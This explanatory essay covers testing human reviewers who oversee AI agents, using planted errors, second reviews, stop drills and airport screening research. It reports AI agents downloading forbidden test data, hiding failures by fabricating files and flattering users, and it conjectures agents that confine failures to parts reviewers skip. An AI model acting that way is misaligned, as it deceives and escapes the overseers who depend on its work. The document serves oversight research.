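An employer can give reviewers time, authority and a safe stop button without knowing whether they catch anything. Many people recommend human review of AI, but few test it. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a survey of AI tools for investigators, calls human oversight "the most proposed and least evaluated component" of responsible AI in that field. The only directly relevant evidence it cites is a test in which ten experts rated deliberately misleading threat reports as genuine just as often as they did authentic ones.

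### What to measure

A checkpoint is worth having if it prevents more harm than it costs:

net benefit = (harm without the checkpoint − harm with it) − cost of review time, delay and wrong stops

At the redesigned refund desk, the agent refers 35 claims a day to reviewers because the written rules don't settle them or they look suspicious. In its plan, the retailer assumed that 2.3 of these would otherwise become wrong payments and that the reviewers would stop 1.9 of them. If a wrong payment costs $150 on average, the reviewers prevent $285 of losses a day. Their time costs $157.50, delays cost $17.50, and stopping two good claims costs $40, which leaves a net benefit of $70 a day. If the reviewers spent the same time but approved everything, the retailer would lose $175 a day on the checkpoint.

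Once a checkpoint exists, nobody sees the harm that would occur without it, so that harm is hard to estimate. Langer and colleagues report that a working group on evaluation suggested comparing an AI system's performance with and without oversight. The retailer could pay a random share of small referred claims without review and see how many turn out to be wrong. Where skipping a check would be dangerous, an employer can plant some errors to estimate what share its reviewers catch.

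### Why approval figures are only hints

A high approval rate can mean careless reviewers or a good agent, as signal detection theory shows. Review times and override rates are just as ambiguous.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes proposed by AI agents. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments per review fell by 22% between people's earliest and latest reviews. Approval of changes written by people fell over the same months, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general.

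The extra approvals look like growing carelessness, and Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation. They had no measure of the code's quality, however, so approvals may have risen because the agents improved. The median time from submission to review also rose, from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Most of that was probably time in the queue, though a manager might take it for greater care.

Some patterns still justify an inquiry. Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking for these:

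- review time falls while the approval rate stays the same
- review time stays flat as cases grow harder
- a reviewer disagrees with the agent less and less often
- a reviewer stops asking for more information when the stakes rise

Yu and colleagues also suggest taking a second look at long runs of approvals. How long a run must be to look suspicious depends on how common errors are. At the original refund desk, where 1% of payments were wrong, even a perfect reviewer had a 37% chance of correctly approving all of the next 100 claims. At the redesigned desk, where about one referred claim in 17 is wrong, that chance is about 0.2%.

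Any of these patterns can have an innocent cause, such as a new screen that makes checks quicker, so the retailer would have to read some of the cases to find the cause. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends looking at the quality of overrides, reports of near misses, and whether reviewers could have changed the outcome.

### Planting errors step by step

Seeding work with deliberate errors directly measures how well oversight catches them. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) propose that the companies building the most advanced AI measure the share of planted flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, that get past both automatic monitors and human reviewers. Their organization, Apollo Research, has already tested automatic reviewers at Anthropic and OpenAI this way. They report that nobody has published a comparable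 test of the people who handle what such monitors flag.

The retailer would start with real mistakes. Its complaints records contain wrong payments that reviewers approved, and a colleague can change the names and dates. The mix of test errors should match the errors that reach reviewers, and it should include missing information. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had AI systems review them. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. People may miss different kinds of errors, but the retailer should test whether its reviewers notice omissions, for example with a summary that leaves out the replacement coat the customer has already received.

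A planted claim must do no harm if the reviewer approves it. The payment system can keep a hidden list of test claims and refuse to pay them. With a coding agent, someone can plant the flaw in a copy of the project that can't be released. One person outside the review team should keep the list and remove every planted error afterwards.

A planted error counts as caught only if the reviewer stops the claim because of that error. The retailer also has to count the good claims that reviewers stop, since a reviewer who stopped every claim would catch every planted error.

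Suppose the retailer plants one error a day and the reviewers catch 35 of the first 50, or 70%. With so few tests, luck matters. A standard formula for the 95% interval around a proportion, named after the statistician Edwin Wilson, is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

where p is the share caught (0.7), n is the number of tests (50) and z is 1.96. It gives an interval of about 56% to 81%. The plan assumed that reviewers would catch 83% (1.9 of 2.3), so they are probably doing worse than that. At 70%, the net benefit falls from $70 a day to about $27. The interval runs from a loss of about $20 to a gain of about $65, so the retailer can't yet be sure that the checkpoint pays for itself.

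If real errors are as easy to catch as planted ones, the hit rate can also be used to estimate how many real errors got through. If the reviewers stopped 80 real wrong payments during those 50 days, about 114 must have reached them (80 ÷ 0.7), and they missed about 34. Allowing for the interval, they missed roughly 20 to 60.

An overall score can hide a specific weakness. Suppose the reviewers caught 32 of 39 planted policy exceptions but only three of 11 planted frauds. Eleven tests are too few to estimate the fraud detection rate precisely (the 95% confidence interval is 10% to 57%), but the retailer has reason to look more closely at how reviewers check for fraud.

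Reviewers should learn the result immediately after each decision, along with the fact that revealed the error. Mitchell and colleagues suggest responding to misses with a break, a change of task or retraining. The pattern of misses can help the retailer choose. If misses cluster late in the day, reviewers probably need breaks. If one reviewer keeps missing the same kind of claim, that person needs training. If everyone misses most of the frauds, the screen probably doesn't show what they need, and the retailer should redesign it.

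### Threat images at airports

Airports have long used seeded errors. Threat image projection inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's real bag, usually for 1% to 4% of bags. When a screener presses a button to report a threat, the system immediately shows whether it was a projection. If it was, the screener examines the bag's X-ray image again without the projection. If not, staff inspect the bag itself.

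In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analyzed nearly 1.2 million projected threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They first asked how many images it takes to tell good screeners from poor ones. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people rather than chance. If the images were hard enough, about 100 per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is adequate for comparing groups. Reaching 0.8, the recommended minimum when a score has consequences for an individual, took 214 images on average, and 0.9 took 481.

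If a small refund desk plants one claim a day and splits them between two reviewers, it will need well over a year to give each reviewer 214. The retailer can learn from the scores how well the desk as a whole is doing, but it shouldn't use them to rank its reviewers.

The airport's scores became less reliable as they rose, because more screeners scored near the maximum. The screeners may have become better at the job or learned to recognize the images. Buser and colleagues advise replacing the easy images when the average hit rate approaches 90%.

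They also compared the scores with results from nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items past the checkpoint. Screeners caught the items in 79% of these tests. The odds of passing a covert test were nearly 50% higher for a screener whose projection score was one standard deviation higher. So the scores predict detection of real objects, although an earlier study found such a link in only one of two data sets. But screeners caught a larger share of the projected threats than of the real ones, so a score of 90% doesn't mean that a screener would stop 90% of real weapons.

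### A trial with reviewers of an agent's research

Researchers have run few comparable tests on people who review AI agents' work. In Anthropic's test of Claude Code, paid testers caught 13.6% of the planted commands. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), which describes an AI agent for scientific research, reports a much smaller trial. Eight people had an hour to find planted errors in a paper about the agent's work. Four had only the paper and the code, and together they found one error, an average of 0.25 each. The other four could also question an "audit agent" with access to the full record of the work, and they found an average of 3.5 each.

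With four people per group, the size of the difference is very uncertain, but it suggests that poor results may reflect what reviewers can look up as much as how hard they try. The score also leaves out any genuine errors that weren't planted. The two groups reported 54 problems in total, and only 15 matched a planted error. The rest may have included both false alarms and genuine errors. In one genuine case, the audit agent helped reveal that the research agent had downloaded test data despite instructions to avoid it.

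### Second reviews of approved work

A second review of a random sample of approvals tests reviewers on real errors, including kinds nobody thought to plant. At the refund desk, a colleague could review some approved claims without seeing the first reviewer's decision.

This takes more work than planting errors. If about 1.8% of referred claims are still wrong after the first review, and the second reviewer catches 70% of those, 100 second reviews will take 15 hours and find about one error. Even if they find none, the true rate could be nearly 3%. The retailer therefore needs to collect results over many months and also count errors found in other ways.

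*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes a similar record for companies that use AI to develop AI. For each piece of work, the company would record what kind of human review it had, how much AI helped with the review, and whether any defects were found during the review, afterwards, or only once the work was in use. A growing share of late discoveries would suggest that review is getting worse, or that the agent is making subtler mistakes.

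### Drills

Seeded errors mostly test whether people notice a problem, not whether they can act on it in time. Employers also need drills in which people have to stop the agent or do its work themselves.

Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI that illustrates the difference. A monitoring system flagged an agent's misbehavior within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the agent kept running for another two and a half hours. In that much time, the refund agent would handle more than 300 claims.

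In a stop drill, a manager might announce without warning that the agent is sending customers duplicate payments. The retailer would time how long someone takes to halt the payments, then check whether any still go out and whether the reviewers can tell which payments the agent had made but not recorded. The drill should be run on a test copy of the system, or on a day when the retailer can hold payments until evening.

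A drill can also test how reviewers handle a sudden surge in work. Pistillo and colleagues point out that if an incident produced 5,000 warnings and people could review only about 50 a week, clearing them would take years. At the refund desk, a faulty update might refer 400 claims in a day instead of 40, creating 60 hours of work. By simulating this in a drill, the retailer would learn whether its reviewers hold the queue and report the problem or start skimming.

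Having people do the agent's work for a morning tests whether they still can. Two reviewers who spend three minutes on each claim can decide 40 claims an hour, but 125 arrive, so the retailer has to choose beforehand which customers can wait. Companies have published little about such drills with AI agents, so the argument for them relies mainly on incidents.

### Comparing checkpoint designs

Before changing a checkpoint, an employer can test the current and proposed versions with the same planted errors, randomly assigning reviewers or cases to each. It should measure errors caught, good work stopped and time taken, because a design can improve one without improving the others.

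In the last of the three user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, twelve people looked for errors in an agent's answers using a new interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. They found errors faster than with the existing display, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were more confident than before that the agent was right. An employer that measured only speed and confidence would have considered the new interface a success.

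With twelve people, the retailer can detect only large differences. It would need about 120 planted errors for each design to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 70% to 85% of errors caught. It could get through these faster in separate sessions with old claims, although reviewers may be more alert when they know they are being tested. Dhanorkar and colleagues similarly complain that oversight research relies heavily on artificial checking tasks and indirect measures.

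### Objections to testing reviewers

Recording how long people look at each case and testing them without warning are forms of workplace surveillance. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that employers may reuse the data to evaluate staff. Airports already use test scores this way to some extent. The EU requires extra training for screeners who score below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalize screeners for their scores. The retailer could tell reviewers that tests take place, agree with them on how it will use the results, and report scores only for the whole desk. It would lose little by not reporting individual scores, since it has too few tests to judge individuals.

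Reviewers may also learn to do well on the test without doing the job better. They might warn each other about planted claims or learn to spot the signs that a claim was planted. They might also stop more claims to be safe, but counting wrong stops discourages this. Second reviews are harder to game because any approval may be sampled.

Planted errors may be easier to catch than real ones. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, tested 83 screeners with projected images from an airport. In about one image in six, the threat lay at an unnatural angle to the objects around it. These threats were easier to detect, but they raised the overall detection rate by only about one percentage point. Images of uncluttered bags had a larger effect. Without them, the detection rate was about 10 points lower, and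 a real attacker would probably choose a cluttered bag. A retailer that plants only obvious mistakes would overrate its reviewers in the same way. Pistillo and colleagues add that people behave differently when they suspect a test, so even realistic errors probably give too favorable a result.

Planting errors also makes errors more common, which changes how people search. Airports partly intend this, to counter the low-prevalence effect. At the original refund desk, ten planted errors a day would have doubled the number of wrong claims, which might have led reviewers to catch more of the real errors. But the measured hit rate would then apply only while the planting continued. At the redesigned desk, one planted error a day raises the share of wrong claims only from about 6% to 8%, so it should distort the hit rate less.

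Buser and colleagues also warn that screeners who see threats only as projections may assume a bag is safe once the system reports that it projected nothing. The researchers therefore want airports to keep running covert tests with real objects. Refund reviewers might similarly start to see every suspicious claim as a test, unless the retailer also tells them about the real errors they stop.

### When approvals become training data

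Careless approval could do further harm if a developer uses it to train the agent. Suppose the agent earns a reward of 1 each time a reviewer approves its work. A reviewer with hit rate h and false alarm rate f approves correct work with probability 1 − f and wrong work with probability 1 − h, so correct work earns h − f more reward on average than wrong work.

With the attentive refund reviewer in the earlier example, being right raises the agent's chance of approval by 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85. With the inattentive one, the increase is only 0.30 − 0.01 = 0.29. When being right makes less difference to approval, anything else that wins approval has relatively more influence on what the agent learns. This could start the feedback loop that Mitchell and colleagues describe, in which agents' work becomes ever easier to approve without reading. They also suggest that an agent able to predict what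 a reviewer won't inspect could confine its failures to those parts of its work.

Evidence supports parts of this loop. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people preferred models that flattered them, and other research in which agents hid failures, for instance by fabricating files. But they call the whole loop "potential", and it remains a conjecture.

The precautions are easy enough to take anyway. When a developer knows whether a payment later proved correct, it can train the agent on that instead of on whether someone approved the payment. It can also leave out approvals from periods when reviewers missed many planted errors. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether an agent's writing becomes more confident or easier to skim as its reviewers tire. A retailer that buys its agent from a supplier should ask whether the supplier trains on the reviewers' decisions.
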